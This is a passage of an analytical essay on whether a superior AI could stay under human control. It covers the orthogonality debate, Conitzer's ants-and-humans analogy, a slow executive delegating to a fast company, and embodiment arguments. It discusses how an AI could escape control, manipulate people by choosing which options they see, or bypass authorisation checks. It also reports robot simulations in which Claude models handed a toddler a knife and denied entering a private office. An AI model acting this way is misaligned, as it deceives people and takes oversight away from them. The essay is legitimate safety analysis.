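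This leads to a dilemma. A program with purely instrumental intelligence stays inside its problem, as AlphaGo does, so it cannot become a threat to humanity. To become one, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise this could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no reason why an AI could have some of these thoughts but not others, yet the standard argument seems to need such a reason.

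If the dilemma is real, an AI able to escape human control would also be able to question a goal such as making paperclips. This is the closest thing in the literature to a serious argument that full superiority would make AI safe, but it does not show that people could control the AI. On this account, more general intelligence would tend to make an AI harder to direct, because people could not count on it to keep any goal they gave it. Müller and Cannon mention that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction is ethically best, though they do not advocate that position.

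They also think that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say that the control problem would then take "a very different shape".

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. But he thinks it would rarely change them, for the same reason that Gandhi would not press a button that made him want to kill. An AI that aims to maximise the number of paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and keeping the old goal will usually produce more.

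He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, and promises to make and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. The maximiser is a superintelligence that takes direction, but it does so because its captor can threaten and reward it. People would have much less to bargain with if a superintelligence were more powerful than they were.

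Häggström also answers the complaint about the arbitrary line. A thought can be accessible to an AI in the sense that the AI can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the AI can come to accept it. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but would be *less* likely than a foolish person to accept it, because it is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is also false, and the AI can consider it and reject it.

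Müller and Cannon anticipated this argument. They say that anyone who treats all goals as equally good should state and justify this assumption, and should accept that "risk" then means only risk by their own standards. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is sceptical of objective moral truths and still discusses ethics almost daily. Müller and Cannon also consider an AI that knows what is right but lacks the motivation to do it. They question whether such an AI is possible, and whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. The second question doesn't apply to Häggström's AI, which is strongly motivated to make paperclips.

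Replying to critics online, Müller and Cannon clarified that their first premise meant a superintelligence would *definitely* be out of human control, and granted that the argument might not need such a strong premise. But they maintained their main point, that an AI would need a high degree of generality to threaten human existence and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

Häggström's distinction between considering a thought and acting on it removes the need for an arbitrary line. His case is weaker on whether the AI would have a fixed final goal at all. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see another goal as worthier, Häggström answered that it would then not have been a paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. He also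 says an agent becomes more intelligent when it improves in at least one dimension of intelligence and gets worse in none, which is close to dominance. If readiness to rethink one's final goals is one of those dimensions, an AI with a fixed final goal could fall behind people in it. Häggström thinks this readiness in people is more likely a symptom of confusion about what they want.

Dung accepts that his argument fails if three contested claims about morality are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them, which is a strong form of *internalism*. According to Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths in a 2020 survey, but only about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He also doubts that internalism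 would stop a superintelligence from behaving badly. Internalists usually accept that an expert on morality could feel no pull to be good, but they deny that such a person makes genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone.

Even if all three claims were true, the AI would obey morality rather than people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example that if the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains would not be the best use of that matter, so people would not survive. They would also have no way to stop the AI, since it would be doing what it knew to be right.

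### Combining the two theses

If the exclusion thesis and the requirement thesis are both true, there cannot be a fully superior AI. AI that is less than fully superior remains possible, whether or not people can fully control it:

| | Fully controllable | Not fully controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully superior** | Impossible if superiority excludes control | Impossible if superiority requires control |
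| **Not fully superior** | Possible | Possible |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one. Suppose an AI is better than every human at science, strategy, persuasion and engineering, but worse than a good assistant at taking direction. By the requirement thesis, it is not fully superior, but only because people cannot control it, so falling short of full superiority does not make it safe. Dung also thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity without being superintelligent, by being ahead in some strategically important domains.

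Writers can produce the same contradiction through their definitions of "superhuman". Yampolskiy quotes a description of superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". Mitchell would not call a machine "superhuman" if it didn't grasp what people mean. If someone added to her definition that the machine must also do what people mean, even when they want to constrain it, no machine could meet both definitions. People would then need another word for machines that meet only the first definition, and those machines would be no easier to control.

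The contradiction also depends on using "superior" in the same sense throughout, but the requirement thesis relies on dominance and the exclusion thesis relies on conflict superiority. One way to connect the two senses is to count "getting one's way against the other side" as one of the respects in which AI and humans are compared. A fully superior AI would then have to be better at this too. But adding this ability makes the exclusion thesis nearly true by definition, just as adding "being controllable" does for the requirement thesis.

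The two theses no longer contradict each other if each is weakened to what its argument can support. Ashby's law gives a good reason to think that people could not have *full* control over a superior AI. The comparison with a human assistant suggests at most that a fully superior AI would be able to take direction better than any person can. Whether it would take direction depends on its goals, unless people have some power over it that does not depend on those goals. One proposal is that the AI would need a body that people could harm, but this requires further premises.

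### Whether control would hold a superior AI back

A converse worry is that control would keep an AI from being superior, because a system that does only what people tell it to do can do no better than they can. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, rejected part of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which criticises the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener concluded that these programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". This was true in the sense that the makers could not foresee the programs' moves, but they could still have turned the programs off.

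Wiener did think that control and intelligence conflict in another way. People want a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined that Greek philosophers enslaved in ancient Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. The example works well for human slaves, who have their own wishes and every reason to resent their position, but it is weaker for AI. If more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a highly intelligent AI could have serving people as its only goal.

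A controlled AI can do better than its controller, and the worry that it can't confuses having control with exercising it. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 95% of the time, while its human supervisor, who can always override it, would be right 80% of the time. If the supervisor overrides the AI whenever they disagree, 80% of the final decisions are right, the same as without the AI. If the supervisor never overrides it, 95% are right. If the supervisor overrides it only when sure of a mistake, and in this way catches a fifth of the AI's errors without adding any, 96% are right.

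Orders can still make the results worse. A chess engine ordered to sacrifice its queen will probably lose, however well it could have played. The engine is still better at chess than the person giving the orders, but nobody could tell that from watching the game.

Speed is a harder problem, because preserving the power to intervene can require slowing the AI down. If an AI makes a thousand decisions a second and a person needs one second to review each, the person can approve every decision in advance only if the AI runs a thousand times more slowly. Wiener also saw this problem, and wrote that a car may already have hit the wall by the time its driver reacts. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machines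 at any time, but did not know there was a reason to.

People could reduce this loss of speed by reviewing in advance only the decisions they could not reverse later. The AI could then make most decisions at full speed. It would be slower than an AI with no supervisor but could still be much faster than any human. However, someone would have to identify the irreversible decisions, and if only the AI could do that reliably, the supervisor would depend on the AI to judge when to ask for review.

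## Whether obedience from a far superior AI is control

An AI far superior to people might carry out every order they gave and still leave them unable to tell what their orders had led to. A driver who tells a car to stop, by contrast, can see whether it has stopped. Whether the AI's obedience would count as control depends on how much people must understand about what they direct, and on what they could do if the AI stopped obeying.

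### Seven ways to serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes obedience and asks whether it would be worth having. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human could have thought of, so no human can give an example of one. Conitzer therefore uses an analogy in which humans stand in for the AI and ants stand in for humans. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, and writes short memoirs by seven of these humans. The humans succeed if they do what the ants would want, understood in the ants' own concepts, since people hope for at least that much say over AI. He also assumes that the ants' brains stay as they are.

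In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants' colony and spear anteaters, even at some risk to themselves. The ants get reliable help with problems they understand. But humans who do nothing else never learn what an infection is, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, and the colonies collapse.

In the second memoir, the humans can do as they like, and they are driven by the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies so that they can kill the anteaters there. Sometimes they are too slow, and the anteater eats a lot of ants first. By the ants' standards, this is worse than having no humans at all. It resembles the stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, except that people can see in hindsight what went wrong in those. The ants could not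 have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards. They might notice only that there were more anteaters and that humans usually killed them, which would give them little reason to want the humans to stop.

The next three memoirs rule out such schemes by restricting how the humans use their knowledge. In the third, they can study freely in their spare time but must do the same jobs as before. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it, and as the ants die, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time to study. Conitzer thinks an AI trained to copy demonstrations could end up like this. In the fourth, the humans may only give the ants information, much like an AI that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, although an ant can't always escape a predator it knows about. They cannot explain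 infectious disease. In the fifth, the humans may act on their theories, but only in ways the ants recognise. They can turn an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the structure of the ant hill. This arrangement finally protects the ants from disease. Human laboratories cover Mars, and the humans are working on how to move the Earth to safety as the sun changes. But the ants can never go to another planet, even if they would have wanted to, because that would require a slightly different ant hill.

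The humans in the last memoir try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer, since an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

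Conitzer finds none of the seven arrangements completely satisfactory. When the humans do only what ants understand, the ants have something like control, but the fungus kills them. The humans can do much more for the ants by going beyond what ants understand, but then the ants play no part in the decisions.

Conitzer doesn't consider an option between these, which is to let the ants judge results instead of actions. An ant can't understand an antifungal, but ants might be able to detect that fewer of their nestmates are dying. Suppose humans could try anything on a few colonies, but had to stop whenever those colonies did worse than colonies without humans. The antifungal would pass this test, and the anteater farms would probably fail. The test wouldn't help with irreversible decisions or with benefits that ants can't detect. It also requires a count of dead ants that the humans can't tamper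 with.

### The lesser superiority that researchers may have in mind

Many talented researchers work on methods that resemble the ones in the memoirs. Conitzer doubts that they are all misguided, and suggests that they may have a more modest kind of AI in mind, perhaps without realising it. He considers five possibilities.

The first possibility is that intelligence cannot go much beyond the human level. AI might then understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one of them after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that humans are near the limit, partly because they appeared so recently. He also points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it.

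He finds it more realistic that an AI could be far ahead of people in speed, scale or engineering but behind them in other ways. Such an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. An AI might also imitate people extremely well with only a shallow understanding, or be able to build a superintelligence without being one itself. The AI that could build one would know nearly as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence, even though they might hope for its help with alignment. An AI might also surpass people intellectually in everything and still not know what it is like to be human.

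This reading seems right for much of today's work, and it limits how far the ant analogy applies. An AI in the second group, which is ahead of people in engineering but whose work can still be explained to them, is more like a brilliant contractor than a human among ants. The analogy applies fully only if people could never learn to understand some important options, which Conitzer thinks is likely but cannot demonstrate.

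Conitzer suggests that aligning an AI like that may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He borrows the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would solve all the others in the class. Programmers often get good enough answers to such problems without solving them in general, and he hopes something similar is possible for alignment.

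### The executive at one-fiftieth speed

Even if people could understand an AI's every thought, it might think too fast for them to keep up. Anthony Aguirre's essay "Control Inversion" (2025) illustrates this with a chief executive who lives at 1/50 the speed of the company. In Jack Clark's retelling in *Import AI 435* (2025), several working weeks pass at the company whenever the executive sleeps. The staff mean well, but they can't keep waiting for someone so slow and so often absent, so they work around the executive and take over more and more decisions.

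One day for the executive is 50 days for the company. If the company works around the clock, as an AI could, it does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks, while the executive sleeps for eight hours. During a one-hour meeting, just over two days pass for the company, and during a week's holiday, almost a year. Aguirre's earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 300 times human speed, 100 days would pass for the company in an eight-hour night.

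Suppose the company refers one question per company day to the executive, who needs ten minutes for each. That makes 50 questions per executive day, or 500 minutes of work, but an eight-hour workday has only 480. When the executive comes back after 16 hours off, 33 questions are waiting, and the oldest has waited a month of company time.

Ordinary chief executives don't approve everything either. According to Ribbonfarm's *CEOs Don't Steer* (2017), they don't steer their companies themselves, although they may back a change of course that other people propose and carry out. The blog apenwarr similarly holds that executives can't enforce a strategy, but can check whether a decision fits the company's values and send it back if it doesn't. So the slow executive has lost less than it first appears. Some ways of delegating would still work at 1/50 speed, and others would not:

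- *Approving each decision* fails, unless the company stops and waits.
- *Being consulted on exceptions* works if they come up less than about once a company day and can wait. Somebody at the company has to recognise them, though.
- *Checking a sample* works against common faults. If 1% of decisions break a rule, 48 random checks have a 38% chance of finding at least one, and five days of such checks have a 91% chance. By then, about eight months have passed at the company. Sampling is almost useless against a single disastrous decision among thousands.
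- *Setting a target and judging the result* works if the result is easy to measure and a failure is not fatal.
- *Setting general rules* works as long as the rules don't go out of date too quickly. An executive who revises them once a month does so about every four company years, roughly as often as many countries elect a government.

Speed also matters less when the company has to wait for something other than thought. If it spends 50 days of its own time planning a new crop and then needs a 100-day growing season to test it, the executive sees one day of planning followed by 100 days of growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* simulates such delays with agents that choose ideas to test, most of which are useless. A superintelligent agent picks the best available idea 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a regular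 agent picks the best one only 10% of the time. The superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than the regular one when tests were fast, but only 2.8 times faster when ten of the steps also needed a slow authorisation.

The simulation assumes that agents cannot get around the authorisations, but the slow executive can't rely on that. The faster an agent is, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting for authorisation, and the more its owners gain by removing the requirement. The same paper acknowledges this commercial incentive, which might well lead the executive's own shareholders to vote for the staff's workarounds.

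### Domination by a friendly AI

Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. He would say that an executive whose orders matter only because the staff are loyal is lucky rather than in control. His argument depends on Pettit's idea of domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone else's choices, which means at will and without having to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected.

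Domination is different from interference. A government interferes when it collects taxes, but in a working democracy it does not dominate the taxpayers, because they can contest the tax and vote the government out. A dog's owner may let it roam the house and never interfere, but the dog is free only as long as the owner chooses. A benevolent dictator is in the owner's position, and so is a superintelligence that could overrule people but happens not to want to.

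Sparrow takes seriously the reply that an obedient AI would only carry out what people had decided, like a civil service under a parliament, but thinks obedience meets only half of what freedom requires. Power is compatible with freedom when it is "hostage to reason", which means that the powerful must listen to reasons and that citizens must be able to check the powerful when reasons fail to convince, in the last resort by overthrowing them. An obedient superintelligence would listen, but people could not overthrow it. Designing it never to want to disobey might help, but Sparrow doubts that people could impose such a limit. If they did, it would also lock in any mistake in the AI's idea of people's interests.

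Sparrow adds Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people to try to please a superintelligence, as dogs try to please their owners. This seems less likely if the AI really does obey, because people would have no need to flatter it unless they suspected that it might stop obeying.

Sparrow takes from other writers the premise that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which he calls "an article of faith" in their literature. His argument therefore doesn't show that people would lose control. If people had a switch that worked whatever the AI wanted, the AI would not dominate them in Pettit's sense. Sparrow does establish a difference between obedience that people can enforce and obedience that the AI could withdraw. Conitzer's ants have only the second kind in all seven memoirs, since even the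 humans who just build bridges could easily destroy the colony. The slow executive is better off as long as the company can't make a payment without the executive's signature.

People could also decide that the benefits of a superior AI justify being dominated by it. Sparrow accepts that this may sometimes be the right decision, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### People already direct experts they don't understand

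Patients choose their surgeons, and parliaments set goals for central banks, without being able to do the work themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines why this works and whether it would also work with a superintelligence that sincerely tried to do its job.

A central bank publishes its minutes, has to justify itself to legislators, and can lose its leaders at the next round of appointments. These checks are largely independent, so a bank whose reasoning is hard to follow can still be held accountable through the others. Rost argues that all three would fail together if the bank were far enough ahead of its overseers in ability, because each check depends on the overseers being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. If three independent checks each miss a serious failure 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but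 if they all depend on one judgement that is wrong 20% of the time, all three miss it 20% of the time.

One way to keep the comparison with experts is to require only a good track record. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can assess this without understanding how it reaches its decisions. Rost considers this the most promising route, but warns that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also shape the measures people use to judge it.

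The ants in the second memoir are slower than their humans and also understand less. The gap in understanding makes a track record hard to trust. If the ants judged their humans by the number of anteaters killed, the farmers would have the best record of all. The slow executive is in a much better position, because the company produces 50 years of results in a single year and the executive understands what they mean. The speed gap gives the executive a longer track record to judge, but it also means that a bad company does more damage before the executive replaces it.

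People might also get help with judging. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, finds it persuasive that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. On this view, people could train an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help align a smarter one, and so on. Computers can check proofs too long for anyone to read, which shows that judging can be far easier than producing. But people could directly check only the first AI in the chain. If each step had a 99% chance of passing on what people want, a chain of 50 steps would have a 61% chance of doing so. If ants started such a chain, the first link would be a creature slightly cleverer than an ant, and it is hard to imagine what the ants would ask it to look for in an anteater farm.

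### Whether the AI could explain its options

A superintelligence that knew what people could understand might be very good at explaining things to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving AI systems the duties of a professional adviser, including being open about what they do and obtaining informed consent for important decisions, so that people have real authority over them. Informed consent does not require full understanding. A patient can agree to an operation without being able to follow it, because patients understand pain, risk and recovery time.

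Rost distinguishes two reasons an explanation might fail. Reasoning is *opaque* if people lack access to it. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult a risk score in sentencing even though the company that made it kept its workings secret. The score used a fairly simple statistical method, so disclosure would have solved the problem. Reasoning is *incomprehensible* if people could not follow it even with full access. Better tools for looking inside an AI would help only with opacity.

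Ants could perhaps consent to the antifungal if someone could convey that fewer of them would die. A trip at close to the speed of light can't be summarised for them in this way, because they can't grasp what matters about it. Humans have language and can learn new concepts, so many more options could be summarised for them. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) lists questions that someone must still be able to ask about an AI's recommendation, such as what it optimised, what evidence it left out and how it could still fail. People could ask these questions without being able to reproduce the AI's reasoning, but they would need some way to check the answers.

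The slow executive can understand any explanation but has time for very few, so the staff have to choose what to explain. If they present three of 1,000 workable plans, the executive makes the final choice, but the staff have already rejected 997. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes the extreme case, an AI that could predict people perfectly. It could bring about whatever choice it wanted just by arranging what people saw, and their control would be an illusion.

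One commenter there replies that the AI could be able to manipulate people but not want to, like a genie that grants a wish in the spirit in which the person made it. That is coherent, and probably a better outcome than most, but it makes people's control depend on the AI's restraint. The executive can partly avoid depending on the staff's restraint by asking an equally fast rival firm which plans the staff left out, but this works only if the two firms don't coordinate.

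### Standing limits

The best of the three replies to the problem of speed is that people could set limits for an AI in advance, just as a speed limit works without anyone supervising each car. For example, a rule against spending more than a million dollars without an executive's signature still applies while the executive is asleep.

Obedience does less for the ants. The rule that protects the ant hill works, because ants know what an ant hill is and the humans respect the rule. But humans could build anteater farms without disturbing any ant hill, and ants could not have written a rule against farms because they have no concept of one. People who set limits for a superintelligence would likewise miss whatever they had no concept of. They would do better to limit what it can reach. A rule that keeps all humans on the far side of a river would prevent anteater farms next to the colony without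 mentioning them, but it would also keep out the antifungal, so the ants would again have to choose between safety and help.

Giving powers an expiry date can also help the slower party. In ancient Rome, as Rost recounts, the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. If the slow executive gave the company its powers for six months of company time, they would run out after about three and a half executive days. Renewing them twice a week is manageable, and if the executive notices something wrong or falls ill, the powers will lapse without any action.

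Rost says the Roman arrangement worked because of conditions outside the rule. The dictator was only somewhat more powerful than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. For the company, the equivalent might be a bank that stops its payments on the expiry date. If the company also comes to run the bank, its powers will lapse only if the company lets them.

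## Whether AI can be fully superior without a human body and life

The examples of the ants and the slow executive both assume that one side is already far ahead of the other. Some philosophers deny that AI could ever be fully superior to people, because it has no human body and has not lived a human life. But lacking these might limit what AI can do, or it might limit only what AI can experience, which is very different.

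### Dreyfus on knowledge without rules

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who described people as bodies at home in a world, not minds looking at it from outside. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (Fjelland, 2024) summarises Dreyfus's argument that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have "no body, no childhood and no cultural practice".

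Most AI programs of the time applied rules to symbols, but Dreyfus thought people's knowledge of ordinary life does not have this form. Fjelland illustrates the point with pauses in conversation. The right length for a pause differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party, and also depends on the other person's social standing and whether they have just looked at their phone. Anyone writing rules for this would need further rules about when each rule applies.

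Russell and his fellow computer scientist Peter Norvig replied that the title should have referred only to systems that apply logical rules and cannot learn, not to computers in general. Programs that learn from examples don't need anyone to write the rules down. With this reply, Russell and Norvig concede half of Dreyfus's argument, since the programs that acquired a good deal of common sense did so by learning. The other half, that only a creature with a body and an upbringing could learn common sense, doesn't follow, because a program can learn from the enormous written record left by people with bodies and childhoods.

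### Four claims about bodies and lives

People who say that AI needs a human body or life may mean any of the following:

- Intelligence needs a body.
- Human concepts come from bodily experience.
- Judgement needs something at stake.
- Knowing what human life is like requires living it.

*Contingent Intelligence* (Bouhlaoui, 2025) combines versions of all four arguments into a single case against human-level AI. But the arguments need different evidence and would put different limits on AI.

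The claim that intelligence needs a body is a claim about performance, because it implies that a program without one will fail at tasks that take intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025) defend a moderate version in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. They think that the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, required invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment as well as language. In their view, chatbots now fall short only in embodiment and, apparently, in awareness. OpenAI's model solved the open mathematical problems in October 2026, which counts against their view if those solutions are achievements of the same kind. A defender could reply that mathematics depends less on the body than music does, but then the claim would no longer be about intelligence in general.

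An AI could also get a robot body. Bouhlaoui argues that this would not be enough, because a robot has no bodily needs, is not vulnerable as an organism is, and did not evolve together with its mind. This changes the claim from "intelligence needs a body" to "intelligence needs life". Supporting the new claim would require finding tasks that living things can do and robots can't, and showing that being alive makes the difference.

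The claim about concepts comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued in 1999 that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience through systematic metaphor. People speak of prices going up, of leaving the past behind, and of grasping an idea. Lakoff and Johnson hold that these are more than figures of speech because people think about quantity in terms of height, time in terms of movement, and understanding in terms of holding something.

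Bouhlaoui infers that an AI trained on descriptions of the world has no genuine understanding of such concepts. But how people acquired a concept doesn't determine who else can use it. A surveyor has to walk the hills to draw a map, but someone who has never been there can use it to find the shortest route, and is at a disadvantage only where the map is incomplete or out of date. By analogy, an AI that learned mostly from text should reason well about rising prices and less well about actual heights and distances. Researchers found roughly this with *Humanity's First Exam*, where most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. So Lakoff and Johnson's claim, if true, is a reason to expect weak spots in performance, but not to expect them to last once AI can practise with cameras and hands.

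### Judgement and what is at stake

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgement* in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is manipulating representations, which he thinks is all that AI does, whether a program follows rules or learns from data. Judgement requires an agent to check its representations against the world they describe. For example, if Smith seemed to see the coffee cup in front of him leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and he would look for the mistake.

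Cantwell Smith argues that a system can do this only if something is at stake for it. It has to be vulnerable to real threats and care whether it is right, or "give a damn", as the philosopher John Haugeland put it. He concludes that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, will not produce systems equal to humans, even with more data, faster processors and better algorithms.

If this claim is right, an AI's performance would be limited too, because without judgement it would make mistakes that a sensible adult would not. Cantwell Smith points out that people entrust childcare to adults because a child, after allowing a catastrophe, might protest, "But I did everything you said!" *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports failures like this from tests of five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always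 behaved well when the scenarios were written descriptions, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures are not estimates of how often a household robot would do such things, but the models' much worse behaviour in the simulations is what Cantwell Smith would predict.

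It is less clear that having something at stake would fix this problem. A model that hands over a knife because it has not recognised it needs better perception rather than something to lose. Stakes can also make judgement worse, which is why a judge with a financial interest in a case has to step aside. Cantwell Smith could reply that he means caring about the truth rather than the outcome. But performance depends on the system noticing and correcting beliefs that don't fit the world, and engineers can train for that directly. If the system does this reliably, caring would make a further difference only to what it experiences.

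### Nagel's bat

The claim about knowing human life from the inside goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their high-pitched cries. A scientist could know how every nerve cell involved works and still not know what this is like for the bat. In Nagel's view, descriptions from the outside leave out the bat's own point of view. Similarly, an AI might read everything anyone has written about grief and still lack something that every mourner knows.

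Unlike the claims about bodies and judgement, this one rules out AI superiority only in experience. Engineers built sonar that detects submarines many kilometres away without knowing what echolocation is like for a bat, and many good obstetricians have never given birth. Bouhlaoui, following Heidegger, argues that awareness of death makes people's choices meaningful to them, and that a machine that could run indefinitely would lack this. Even if that is true, it doesn't imply that the machine would choose badly.

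As with the capacity to love or grieve, knowing what one's own life is like matters for full superiority only if it counts as one of the respects in which beings are compared. If it does, nobody could be fully superior to anybody else, because every bat knows better than any human what it is like to be a bat, and each person knows better than anyone else what it is like to be themselves.

The value of some services also depends on who provides them. A widow may want to talk to someone else who has lost a husband, and she may be disappointed to learn that a machine wrote the kind words she received, even if no friend could have written better ones. People could keep this advantage however much AI improves, because it does not come from the quality of the words.

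### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

A more ambitious argument would set a limit on performance whether or not an AI has a body. In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, maintain that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith is a philosopher (and a different Smith from the one who wrote about judgement). Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, analyses the first edition, whose core argument the second keeps. In a simplified form, it runs:

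1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, and therefore nobody can build a superior one.

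"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A complex system, such as the weather or an economy, has no fixed boundary, unlike a clock, which engineers can consider in isolation and whose parts follow strict rules. A complex system's behaviour can depend on its distant past, and averaging over time loses information about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but still can't model what the worm does.

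Landgrebe and Smith add that even an approximate model will "deviate exponentially from reality". For example, if an error of one part in a billion doubles every second, it is as large as the quantity itself after 30 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely at the start delays this by only ten seconds.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replies that step 4 could mean either that nobody currently knows a method for modelling complex systems or that no such method can exist. The argument requires the second meaning. Landgrebe and Smith assert it and compare it to Turing's result on the halting problem, but unlike Turing, they have no proof. They rely on the failure of existing methods and on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such a method would require.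 Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He concludes that the argument shows at most that human-level AI is practically impossible with today's mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

This is a good reply to the claim about mathematics, but practical impossibility would be enough to support the claim in the book's title. If building such a machine were too difficult for anyone ever to manage, machines still would not rule the world. The first two steps therefore matter more than the fourth.

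Rapaport objects to step 1 by distinguishing two ways of reproducing what a mind does. *Emulating* it means getting the same results in the same way, while *simulating* it means getting the same results in any way, which is all that most AI researchers want. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* makes the same objection, pointing out that Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from Kasparov. On this view, what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world.

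Step 2 is doubtful even for emulation. An exact copy of someone's brain would soon be thinking different thoughts from the original, since the two would see and hear slightly different things and the differences would grow. A month later, the copy would be useless for predicting what the original was about to say, but it would be just as intelligent. Exponential divergence is therefore a problem for forecasting a particular brain, but not for building an intelligent one. Rapaport notes that there is no "generic brain" to copy, and that an AI would only have to fall within the range of human ability.

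He also objects to Landgrebe and Smith's standard of perfection. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. All models must leave things out, because an agent that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A hot-air balloon pilot, for instance, does not need to know what each atom of the gas is doing.

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that the argument from complexity shows that *alignment*, rather than AI, is impossible. People often build things they don't understand. If an intelligent system is too complex to model, developers may still build one, but nobody will be able to formally guarantee that it is safe. Without its first two steps, then, the argument somewhat supports the view that people could not fully control a superior AI. Fjelland accepts that human-level AI is impossible but does not find this reassuring,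 because machines that fall short of that level could still do serious harm through their effects on the people who use them.

### Grounding without a body

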